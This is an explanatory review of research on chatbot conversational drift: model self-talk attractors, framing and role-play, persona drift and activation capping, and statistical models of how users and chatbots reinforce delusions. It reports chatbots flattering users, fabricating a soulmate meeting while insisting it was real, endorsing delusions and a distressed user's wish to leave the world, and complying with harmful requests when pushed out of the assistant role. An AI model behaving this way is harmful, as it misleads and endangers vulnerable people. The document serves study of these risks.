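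The best-known example appears in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on the model's testing before release). The company connected two copies of the model with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They moved on to effusive thanks, and by 30 turns most had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness. Some conversations included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times in each. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

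When the copies of Claude could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually had not reached the spiritual stage. Even when automated safety tests gave Claude a specific job or role, about 13 per cent of conversations reached that stage within 50 turns.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) mention one possible explanation, which they credit to the writer Scott Alexander. If each copy slightly amplifies its partner's tendencies, a small bias will compound over many turns. A faint interest in consciousness or a habit of saying thank you could then take over the conversation.

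Other models drift too, but not all to the same topic. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of the same model talk to each other, with five 60-message conversations for each of seven models from six companies. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual state in the first half and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of later tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 most often talked about performativity, and Haiku 4.5 about the conversation itself. An attractor can therefore change between versions of a chatbot.

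A conversation can also become repetitive instead of moving to higher stakes. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of models began from 50 different opening sentences. In 35 of the conversations, the models began repeating each other's words within 25 turns.

### When two different models talk

Ko and Geiping studied attractors in debates on 20 controversial topics. Each debate lasted 20 turns, with one model assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. The researchers converted every response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic to compare debates on different subjects. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final responses clustered separately from those of other models. Most of this pattern remained when they removed the assigned sides.

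They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner. Let s be the point where a model ends up when talking to a copy of itself, p the point where its partner ends up with a copy of itself, and m the point where the model ends up when the two talk to each other. The pull towards the partner is:

α = (m − s) · (p − s) ÷ |p − s|²

An α of 0 means that the model did not move towards its partner's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it moved the whole distance in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with an average of 0.665, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with 0.266. These values are probably somewhat too high, because s appears in both brackets and chance variation in s pushes α above 0 even when the partner has no effect. The models also moved sideways, by about 0.8 of the distance between the two endpoints, so their conversations were not simple blends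 of two styles.

Some specific habits also spread. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, while the partners of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. But a loop can amplify a way of talking without making opinions more extreme. On a questionnaire about the topic after each turn, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral, whichever side they had to argue, while Grok remained strongly supportive.

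A lofty topic also doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models harmful requests after the models had held long conversations with themselves. The models responded safely more often than before, except for those that had little room to improve. The spiritual content may not be the reason, because DeepSeek also became harder to misuse after a conversation about arithmetic.

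### From two models to a model and a person

Conversations between models show which way a chatbot tends to drift when nobody corrects it, but they are a poor guide to how far it will drift with a person. Suppose a model returns a theme 10 per cent stronger than it received it. When two copies talk, each exchange of two messages strengthens the theme by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, making it about 17 times as strong after 15 exchanges. If a person replaces one copy and returns the theme at 80 per cent of its strength, the factor falls to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and only about a seventh of the theme's original strength remains after 15 exchanges. But if the person returns the theme 20 per cent stronger, the factor rises to 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32, and the theme grows faster than it does between two models.

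A person may also find the chatbot's enthusiasm odd, but two copies of a model are unlikely to question each other's enthusiasm because they share the same biases.

The similarity between the spiritual attractor and the 19 harmful histories is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both are full of talk about awakening and consciousness, and in the histories these themes appeared in 41.7 per cent of the chatbots' messages but only 19.3 per cent of the users'. The chatbots may have been pulling the conversations towards these themes, but chatbots also often write longer messages than users, which leaves more room for any given theme. Most of the histories also involved GPT-4o, whereas the best evidence for the spiritual attractor comes from Claude and a few other models. The only OpenAI model that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested in these conversations, GPT-4.1 nano, mostly did not enter that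 state.

A conversation is most like self-talk when the user lets the chatbot choose its direction. One of the 19 participants asked for mind-blowing insights about philosophy, the mind and reality. The chatbot's answers grew less and less grounded until it proposed a new framework for physics called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then helped to develop.

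## Framing: what kind of conversation the two take it to be

How a user and a chatbot frame their conversation affects which replies seem fitting. For example, a chatbot can reasonably write "I'll be waiting for you by the sea" in a screenplay, but it would be cruel to send that line to somebody who is about to drive to the coast.

### How a frame forms

The most direct way to set a frame is to ask for one, for example by telling a chatbot to play a ship's captain. A name can also set a frame, but less noticeably. Once the user calls the chatbot "Captain", or the chatbot picks a name for itself, it has a character to continue in later replies. A shared story supplies characters and past events that either party can refer back to. Confiding in the chatbot also sets a frame, because someone who writes "I've never told anyone this" is no longer just asking for information.

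Each reply that fits the frame confirms it. After twenty affectionate messages, a chatbot is more likely to write another than to remind the user that it is software. The user may also find it awkward to step out of a story that is going well. Some users deliberately carry a frame from one conversation to another. One of the 19 people whose chat histories Moore and colleagues studied asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into several conversations.

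A frame also gives the user a role. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had built a mathematical framework that could change the world. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) analyses his conversations as a shared story in which Brooks was the hero on a lonely quest and the chatbot, under the name Lawrence, was his gifted helper. These roles cut him off from other people. In such a story, an expert who doesn't reply can seem like one more obstacle. Brooks stopped believing the story after he asked Gemini, the chatbot he used for work, which told him he had seen a language model produce a convincing but false narrative.

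### From a screenplay to a beach

Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, had worked on her scripts with ChatGPT almost daily for about a year and a half. CBS News reports that in April 2025 she asked it how long they had been working on stories together. It gave the right answer, then added that they had been "building worlds" for much longer. Small, who believes in past lives, wanted to know more.

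Bond (2026), in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, reports that the chatbot then named itself Solara and told Small about her earlier lives, saying she had known the same soulmate in 87 of them. Small was soon spending more than ten hours a day with it. The chatbot gave her a date and a place near her home where the soulmate would be waiting, and described what the woman would be wearing. When Small checked the spot beforehand and couldn't find the bench it had mentioned, the chatbot moved the meeting to a beach a mile away.

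Nobody came. When Small asked what had happened, the chatbot switched from Solara's voice to the generic one ChatGPT uses in a new conversation, and apologised if it had led her to expect something in real life. Then it went back to being Solara and told her the soulmate wasn't ready. Small waited a second time, at a bookstore in May, before she stopped believing it.

Small is firm that she never asked for role-play. Yet almost everything the chatbot wrote would have suited a writing partner inventing a fantasy romance, and the two had been inventing stories together for eighteen months. The context may still have looked like fiction while Small took the replies to be about her own life. She blames a change to ChatGPT's memory that month, which let it draw on all of a user's past conversations. That could have brought material from her scripts into other chats, though nobody has shown that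 it did. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering can't have started the episode, because OpenAI released it in late April, after Solara had promised the meeting.

### Why sincere belief can look like fiction

A novelist and a believer can send a chatbot the same message. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, has rules for judging whether a user has come to believe something false, and the default verdict is "Unknown". A comment such as "That makes sense" does not count as belief, and someone who takes part in a spiritual or creative framework without expressing literal belief in it counts as not believing. These rules keep novelists from being wrongly classified as believers, but they will miss a believer who never states the belief.

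The mistake can be dangerous. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses a man called Chail, who in 2021 was planning to kill the Queen at Windsor Castle. He told his chatbot girlfriend, Sarai, that he was a Sith assassin, a type of *Star Wars* villain, and asked whether it still loved him. "Absolutely I do," it replied. Out of context, the exchange could pass for a game, since many people who chat with an artificial girlfriend enjoy invented characters.

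Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, and the same misreading can appear there explicitly. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on messages from people who had experienced delusions. Its reasoning frequently justified a reply by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. One user wanted to travel the world telling the story of the AI's "inception". According to the reasoning, the model shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but within the narrative it was alive through the user's love. The reply then called the journey the mission it was born for. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a higher reasoning setting, the fall in delusional behaviours was too small to distinguish from chance.

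Questions about reality are a better clue than vocabulary to whether a user thinks the conversation is fiction. A person who knows that a character is invented has little reason to ask whether the character will really turn up, or to report that there is no bench. Small did both. She repeatedly asked whether what she was reading was true, and each time the chatbot insisted that it was. But by the time a user reports back from the beach, they are already acting on the belief that the character is real.

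### Finding the assistant character inside a model

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for changes of character in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal workings are open to researchers.

Each model played 275 roles, including editor, jester and oracle. For each role, it answered the same 240 questions under five differently worded instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded answers in which the role didn't show and averaged the model's activations over the rest. This gave them a list of numbers for each role, which they could treat as a point in space. They made a similar point for the model's ordinary assistant character, using answers it gave when told to be itself or given no instructions.

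The points differed most along a line from fantastical roles such as ghost and bard to sober ones such as reviewer and consultant. The ordinary assistant was almost at the sober end. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average of all the fully played roles from the assistant's point and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Any reply's position along this axis is a single number that measures how assistant-like the model's internal state is.

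To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it while the models were writing. Qwen normally introduced itself as a language model, even when told to play an economist. When they pushed it away from the assistant end, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes gave Llama and Gemma a mystical, theatrical style. Delusional spirals often contain similar language, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that the same internal shift causes them.

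The team then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This persona drift, a gradual move away from the usual assistant character, occurred in all three models with each of the three simulated users.

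| Messages that kept the model near the assistant end | Messages that led to drift |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressing the model to reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Demanding to know what its existence feels like |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Asking for writing in a particular author's voice |
| Practical "how do I" questions | Disclosing emotional vulnerability |

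Some writing help, such as tightening a paragraph, therefore keeps a model in its assistant character, while other help, such as speaking as somebody else, moves it out. A screenwriter who alternates between the two would repeatedly move the model in and out.

### Where the loop keeps its memory

Lu and colleagues also measured how well the user's latest message predicts the model's position on the axis in its next reply. They turned 15,000 user messages into numbers that represent their meaning and fitted a regression. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position (R-squared of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how much that position had changed since the previous reply.

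Two imaginary models illustrate this difference, with the assistant end of the axis set at 10. In the first model, each message sets the position regardless of what came before, so a coding question always puts it at 9 and a painful confession always puts it at 4. Knowing that the latest message is a confession is then enough to work out the position but not the change, which is a drop of 5 after a coding question and zero after another confession. In the second model, each message moves the position from where it was, and a confession always lowers it by 2. The change can then be worked out from the message alone, but the position depends on the whole history. The measurements look much more like the first model.

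This evidence suggests that how far a reply falls from the assistant end depends mainly on the user's latest message, not on drift building up inside the model. That message is partly a response to the model's previous reply, so much of the influence of earlier replies comes through what the user writes next. A return to practical questions should therefore bring the model back, and in one test it did. Qwen had been playing a dealer in inside information and had complied with every unethical request. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

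The earlier conversation may still have an effect that the regression doesn't isolate, because a user's latest message usually resembles the ones before it and its predictive power includes some of theirs. A cleaner test keeps the latest message the same and changes only what precedes it. When Moore and colleagues did this, every 100 extra messages of context raised the rate of romantic and similar relationship behaviours by about 6 percentage points.

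Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, ran the same kind of test on long coding sessions. They asked models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" after either a real session or meaningless filler of the same length. After the filler, a model tended to answer that it had no preferences, whereas after the session it might choose Python. The shift was already present at the first point they measured and declined slightly from there, and text from an unrelated session produced a shift of about the same size. Context therefore affected the answers, but here too the effect did not keep growing with each turn. Neither experiment can show how people carry a frame forward, including through the influence of their own earlier messages, which Mehta and colleagues examine in real chat logs.

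### Activation capping

If bad replies come with a low position on the axis, one remedy is to stop the position from falling. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. While the model writes, software adjusts its activations h at several layers, the successive stages of its computation:

h(new) = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and h·v is the position of the activations along it. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for this position, the threshold τ.

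Suppose a model had only two activations, with h = (2, 7), v = (1, 0) and τ = 5. The position is 2, which is 3 below the floor, so the minimum in the formula is −3. Subtracting −3 × (1, 0) from h gives (5, 7). This raises the position to the floor and leaves the second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, unchanged. If h had been (6, 7), the minimum would have been 0 and the formula would have changed nothing.

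The researchers set the floor near the typical position of the model's ordinary assistant replies and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. With the floor in place, the models gave nearly 60 per cent fewer harmful replies to prompts designed to make them play a harmful character. Their scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not decline.

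They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user grew convinced that they were uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. The original Qwen told the user they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped one hedged and nudged them towards healthier behaviour. In another, a simulated user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind. The original model endorsed this, but the capped model recognised it as a sign of serious distress.

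The replies in these replays were better, but it is unclear whether the conversations would have gone better too. The user's messages were originally written in response to the uncapped model and stayed the same in the replays, so nobody knows whether a real person would have calmed down, argued or left. The method also requires access to a model's internals, and Lu and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models without reasoning. They acknowledge that a single linear direction probably leaves out part of what makes up the assistant character.

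Later work gives two more reasons for caution. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back along the same axis after a coding session. Its internal position recovered, but its answers became slightly less assistant-like, so a healthy reading on the axis need not mean healthy behaviour. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because they used a steady push rather than a floor and measured stated preferences rather than harm. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found a similarity of 0.62 between the Chinese and English axes in Qwen3 models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A floor set using English conversations might therefore work less well in Chinese.

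### Do newer models drift less?

Some newer models drift less than their predecessors, but drift has not fallen steadily with each release. In Ding and colleagues' main comparison, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like wording after a real coding session than after filler. In their later tests, which included newer models, the drop shrank from 0.49 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 0.01 for GPT-6, but grew from 0.04 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 1.20 for Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped by 0.16. The size of the drop depends on which model does the scoring, although all five families of judge models ranked GPT-5.5 as less steady than Opus 4.8.

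These figures are weak evidence about harmful conversations, since having a favourite programming language is harmless. *DelusionEval* is more relevant, but its results are also mixed. Relationship behaviours, such as declaring love or claiming a unique bond, fell from 36.0 per cent in GPT-4o to 11.1 per cent in GPT-5.4. Among the Claude models that Moore and colleagues tested, the rate was 13.6 per cent for the small Haiku 4.5 and 27.0 per cent for the larger and newer Opus 4.7.

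Models also drift out of assigned roles. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports on 100-turn conversations with chatbots instructed to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic ones grew less adversarial and the cold ones warmer, each moving back towards its model's default manner. This need not conflict with the drift away from the assistant that Lu and colleagues found, since in both cases the model may be following the recent conversation more closely than the character it started with. Ko and Geiping mention a 2024 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. A common explanation is that a model gives its opening instructions less weight as the text after them grows.

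If so, repeating the instructions should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 simulated conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Without reminders, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54.

| Added during the conversation | Reduction in the rate of fading |
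|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% |
| The full description of the role again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the particular behaviours that had faded | 87% |

None of these stopped the fading altogether. The last result probably overstates how well the method works, because the same questionnaire items shaped the instructions and measured their success. Timing reminders by how far the model had drifted worked no better overall than a fixed schedule.

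A reminder can also restore the assistant character. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange telling the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and its average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. An exchange in the same format about converting units raised it to 2.00, so part of the gain came from any fresh, businesslike interruption. The reminder also came close to dictating the answers to the test questions, so the result isn't evidence that one sentence would keep a model in the assistant character with a user who is in love with it.

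### When leaving the assistant character does no harm

Many users need a chatbot that can leave its assistant character. A novelist needs a villain who doesn't apologise, and someone dreading a talk with their father may want to rehearse it with a chatbot that answers as he would. Leins and colleagues wanted stable simulated students because researchers use them to test tutoring systems and teacher training, and a student who turns into a helpful assistant halfway through fails that purpose. Lu and colleagues checked activation capping with four ability tests, but none of them tested fiction, so how much it harms such users is unknown.

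Emotional talk can be defended in a similar way. It was one of the strongest causes of drift in the simulated conversations, but in Heffner and colleagues' experiment it was also where chatting had its largest advantage over keeping a journal. Personal talk also doesn't always draw a chatbot out of its assigned role. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports that a voice assistant for older adults left its role in 455 of its 4,338 turns. During sessions about physical wellness, the rate rose from 3 per cent at the start to 38 per cent in the later middle, but in sessions about the person's past it never exceeded 6 per cent.

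Lu and colleagues write that some alternative characters are harmless. They had Qwen play each of the 275 roles and then made a harmful request. Qwen complied more often the further its first answer lay from the assistant end (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52), and very rarely when that answer lay near it. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far out, but the demon was more harmful. Distance from the assistant makes bad behaviour possible, and how harmful the model becomes also depends heavily on the character.

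A model can also mislead people without leaving its assistant character. The default chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle did so just through the examples it chose. Brooks's false discovery was in mathematics, a subject where a chatbot can sound like a competent assistant throughout. A monitor that tracked only the Assistant Axis might flag neither case.

The risk in Small's conversations arose because the chatbot kept producing what read like a story while she kept asking whether it was true. Actors improvising a scene stop when one of them asks in earnest whether something is wrong. A chatbot can do something similar by saying what kind of conversation it takes the exchange to be. One message in *DelusionEval* was a lyrical passage in which the writer sank into the chatbot's lap. GPT-5.4 answered as the lover. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini called the passage intimate and lyrical,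 and offered to help continue it in the same voice. That reply still helps someone who wants to keep writing, and it lets someone who meant every word see that the chatbot took the passage as a piece of writing. Bond reports that Small still uses chatbots and finds them helpful, but forces them back into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels herself being drawn in.

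## Who drives the loop: separating the user's influence from the chatbot's

ChatGPT's inventions and Micky Small's belief in past lives both contributed to the story of her soulmate, but it is unclear how much difference a more sceptical chatbot would have made. It might have ended the story in April, or Small might have found a similar story elsewhere.

Separating the user's influence from the chatbot's is even harder when the user develops delusions, because delusions also arise in people who have never used a chatbot. On one account, the conversation causes much of the harm. On another, the illness would have developed anyway, and the chatbot supplied the subject of the delusions.

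### Mutual amplification and the rival account

Dohnány and colleagues call the first account bidirectional belief amplification. The user's suspicion and the chatbot's validation strengthen each other, and at the extreme the result resembles a *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share and reinforce. The researchers expect the process to be stronger in people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Two of the researchers report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at UK clinics.

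They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both sides. The simulated user always began by saying that the team had not invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. Some users had instructions to be more paranoid than others, and the chatbot used one of six styles, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A separate copy of the model then rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

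Each side's paranoia predicted the paranoia in the other's next message, even after adjustment for each side's own previous score. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. With these coefficients, a shared rise in paranoia would grow only if each side also carried over more than about 59 per cent of its own previous rise. The simulated user was also a language model following instructions, so the result describes how GPT-4o-mini responds to paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

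The rival account treats the chatbot as the latest technology to appear in a familiar illness. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have long believed that radio, television or websites were sending them personal messages. However, they accept that a chatbot differs from a book or film because it answers, so it can more easily go along with a delusion. They therefore disagree with Dohnány and colleagues less than their title suggests.

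A single patient's history can support both accounts. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without enough sleep, and while taking a prescription stimulant, she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it listed traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions resolved with medication.

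Three months later she relapsed. She had stopped taking the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and slept badly while travelling. She was also using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her belief that she was in contact with her brother returned, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

Pierre and colleagues write that the relapse supports the possibility that chatbots' role is "more coincidental than causal". They also conclude from the first set of chat logs that the chatbot clearly helped to form the woman's delusions. The relapse is weak evidence of what would have happened the first time without GPT-4o, because when she relapsed she already had a delusion to return to.

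For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 patients at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their symptoms. In 18 cases they judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and in three that it had brought on new ones in a previously healthy person.

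Those figures suggest that chatbots mostly act on an illness that has already begun. But 17 of the 28 patients (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI in harmless ways, such as looking up recipes. An illness at that stage can still take more than one course, so it might not have become as severe without the chatbot. None of the 28 fell into the category closest to mutual amplification, in which a harmful story develops through dialogue, perhaps because clinicians' notes rarely record a conversation message by message.

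### Four pathways in the chat logs

Chat logs record the order of messages. Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people's donated histories of harmful conversations. A language model had first labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning that it showed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, as opposed to a joke, a metaphor or fiction. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3 per cent of their messages and chatbots in 28.6 per cent of theirs.

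A message that endorses a delusion can affect later messages in four ways. The chatbot can influence the user, the user can influence the chatbot, and each can influence its own later messages. Mehta and colleagues fitted two logistic equations to predict the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it does not.

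log-odds(user endorses) = α(H) + β(CH) × z(CH) + β(HH) × z(HH)

log-odds(chatbot endorses) = α(C) + β(HC) × z(HC) + β(CC) × z(CC)

H stands for the human and C for the chatbot. The source of the influence comes first in each pair, so CH is the chatbot's influence on the human. The α terms set how often each party endorses delusions when neither has done so recently, and each β converts accumulated influence into log-odds.

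The z terms are running totals that fade:

z(now) = e^(−λ) × (z(before) + new endorsements)

Each endorsement adds 1 to the total. The total is then multiplied by e^(−λ) each time the party being influenced takes a turn, and it resets to zero when a new conversation starts. A larger λ makes the influence fade faster, and the influence halves every ln 2 ÷ λ turns (its half-life).

The β values can be misleading because an endorsement's influence starts to fade before it affects any message. From user to chatbot, β is 5.68, but only 22 per cent of a new endorsement's influence is left by the time the chatbot replies. The last column of the table shows the effect on the next message after this fading.

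| Pathway | β | λ | Half-life, in turns | Log-odds added to the next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot (HC) | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 |
| Chatbot to user (CH) | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot to itself (CC) | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 |
| User to self (HH) | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 |

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot merely echoes the user by refitting the equations without the chatbot-to-user pathway. The fit was clearly worse. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which would average about 3 if the pathway added nothing, was 2,988.

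This result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that the pathway explains much of what users wrote. The log-likelihood improved by 1,494 across about 181,000 user messages, so on average the fuller model gave each message's actual label a probability only about 0.8 per cent higher. Most user messages contained no delusion and were easy to predict with either model, so the chatbot's influence could still matter a lot at particular moments.

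### Following one endorsement

Suppose the retired teacher with the quiet blackbirds writes that the birds are sending him messages, after a conversation free of such claims. At the average values, the chatbot's next message would otherwise have about a 7 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion. His message adds 1.25 to the log-odds, which raises the chance to 21 per cent. It adds 0.28 to the log-odds for the second reply, which raises the chance to about 9 per cent, and only 0.06 for the third, when the effect has almost disappeared.

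If instead the chatbot first suggests that the birds are sending messages, the chance that the teacher's next message endorses a delusion rises from 5 to 8 per cent. The chatbot's message adds 0.53 to the log-odds at first, then 0.22, then 0.09.

Mehta and colleagues say that people have a strong but short-lived influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on people. That is correct, but the chatbot's influence overtakes the user's only when both are small. By the third message, the chatbot's influence is 0.09 and the user's is 0.06. Added up over all later messages, one user endorsement adds 1.61 to the chatbot's log-odds, while one chatbot endorsement adds 0.92 to the user's.

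If the chatbot endorses the teacher's idea, that message also influences the chatbot's later ones. It adds 0.95 to the log-odds of the next message, 0.73 to the one after and 0.32 to the fifth. A user's single remark can therefore have a long effect through the reply it provokes, even though its direct effect fades almost at once.

### How repeated endorsements build up

Influence accumulates when new endorsements arrive before the old ones have faded. The first three columns of figures in the table show the log-odds added after the source of the influence makes a run of endorsements, assuming the user and chatbot take turns. The last column gives the average that Mehta and colleagues estimated across the real conversations.

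| Pathway | After 1 | After 3 | After 10 | Average in the real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 1.25 | 1.59 | 1.61 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 0.95 | 2.24 | 3.76 | 1.09 |
| User to self | 0.76 | 1.74 | 2.84 | 0.39 |

When a user repeatedly endorses a delusion, their influence on the chatbot almost stops growing after the second or third endorsement, because the effect of each one fades before the next can add much. The chatbot's influence on itself, however, keeps growing. A chatbot has about a 77 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion if it has already done so ten times in a row and the user never has, compared with about 28 per cent if the user has endorsed it ten times and the chatbot never has.

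The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average because it faded slowly and because chatbots endorsed delusions in nearly twice as large a share of their messages as users did. Each chatbot endorsement adds 4.03 to the log-odds, summed over all the chatbot's later messages. Multiplying this by the chatbots' endorsement rate of 28.6 per cent gives an average of 1.15, close to the 1.09 that Mehta and colleagues estimated.

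Chatbot self-influence was also the steadiest pathway. It multiplied the odds of an endorsement by at least 7.4 in about a quarter of chatbot messages, whereas the chatbot's influence on the user was that strong in fewer than 1% of user messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that a person can start and that then keeps a delusion going. They add that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages may do more to sustain the delusion than sycophancy, which they treat as an exchange between user and chatbot and describe as the main focus of public discussion.

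Whether the whole loop sustains itself depends on the person, because the strength of each pathway varied among the 19 participants. A rough calculation replaces the yes-or-no endorsements of delusions with their expected rates. At the average values, the loop always settles back to endorsements in about 12 per cent of chatbot messages and 6 per cent of user messages, even after a long run of them. If the chatbot's self-influence is one standard deviation above average and everything else stays the same, the loop can also settle at a second level, with endorsements in about 94 per cent of chatbot messages and 16 per cent of user messages.

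Without the chatbot-to-user pathway, the same calculation puts the user at about 6 per cent. If the fitted coefficients measure cause and effect, most of the user's endorsements at the higher level in this illustration therefore depend on the chatbot.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Mehta and colleagues do not claim to have proved causation. They use Granger causality, in which one series of events "causes" another if including it gives better predictions of the second than the second's own past does alone. Barometer readings pass this test for storms without causing them. A randomised experiment would be better evidence, but the researchers judged it unethical to provoke long delusional episodes in people.

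An outside factor such as sleep loss could make it look as if the chatbot caused a user's belief. Suppose a user has been awake for two nights and has privately become convinced that a dead relative is trying to reach them. They first ask a leading question without stating the belief. The chatbot endorses the idea, and the user then states it outright. The endorsement comes before the stated belief, as it would if the chatbot had caused it, but the user was already convinced.

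The equations also allow baselines to differ between participants, but not between conversations. The same person may ask about a tax form in one chat and about cosmic signals in another. Endorsements will cluster in the second chat for as long as the subject lasts, whether or not the chatbot's earlier wording has any effect. The equations can account for such a cluster only through the four pathways, and the slowly fading self-influence terms fit it best. Some of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself may therefore be due to the topic persisting.

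Labelling errors add further uncertainty, because the language model missed about a fifth of the user endorsements that human judges identified. These errors can make the chatbot's influence look larger, even though random errors often make an effect look smaller. If the labels miss a user's earlier expressions of belief, the analysis can wrongly attribute what the user writes next to the chatbot's endorsement of that belief. The labelling model also saw the preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have led it to label a user's ambiguous answer as an endorsement.

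The analysis could underestimate the chatbot's influence too. A yes-or-no label cannot distinguish a hesitant remark from complete conviction, so it misses cases where a belief the user was already expressing grows stronger. The equations also have no term for replies that correct a delusion.

Short experiments provide strong evidence that a chatbot's replies have some effect on users. When Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to an approving or disapproving chatbot, the replies changed how strongly people felt they were in the right. But these effects on ordinary judgements are little evidence of whether a chatbot can turn an odd idea into a delusion.

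Simulated users let researchers change a chatbot's replies without endangering anyone. For *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues had a small language model imitate Reddit users based on five posts from each. One group was drawn from 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. Over 34 turns with a chatbot, these simulated users used increasingly more delusion-related language. In a comparison group based on people who did not post about mental health, such language stayed level or declined.

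The rise was much smaller when the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies based on how much delusion-related language the simulated user was currently using. In the simulation, the outcome therefore depended on both the user's starting point and the chatbot's replies. This fits a version of mutual amplification in which chatbots mainly affect people who are already vulnerable.

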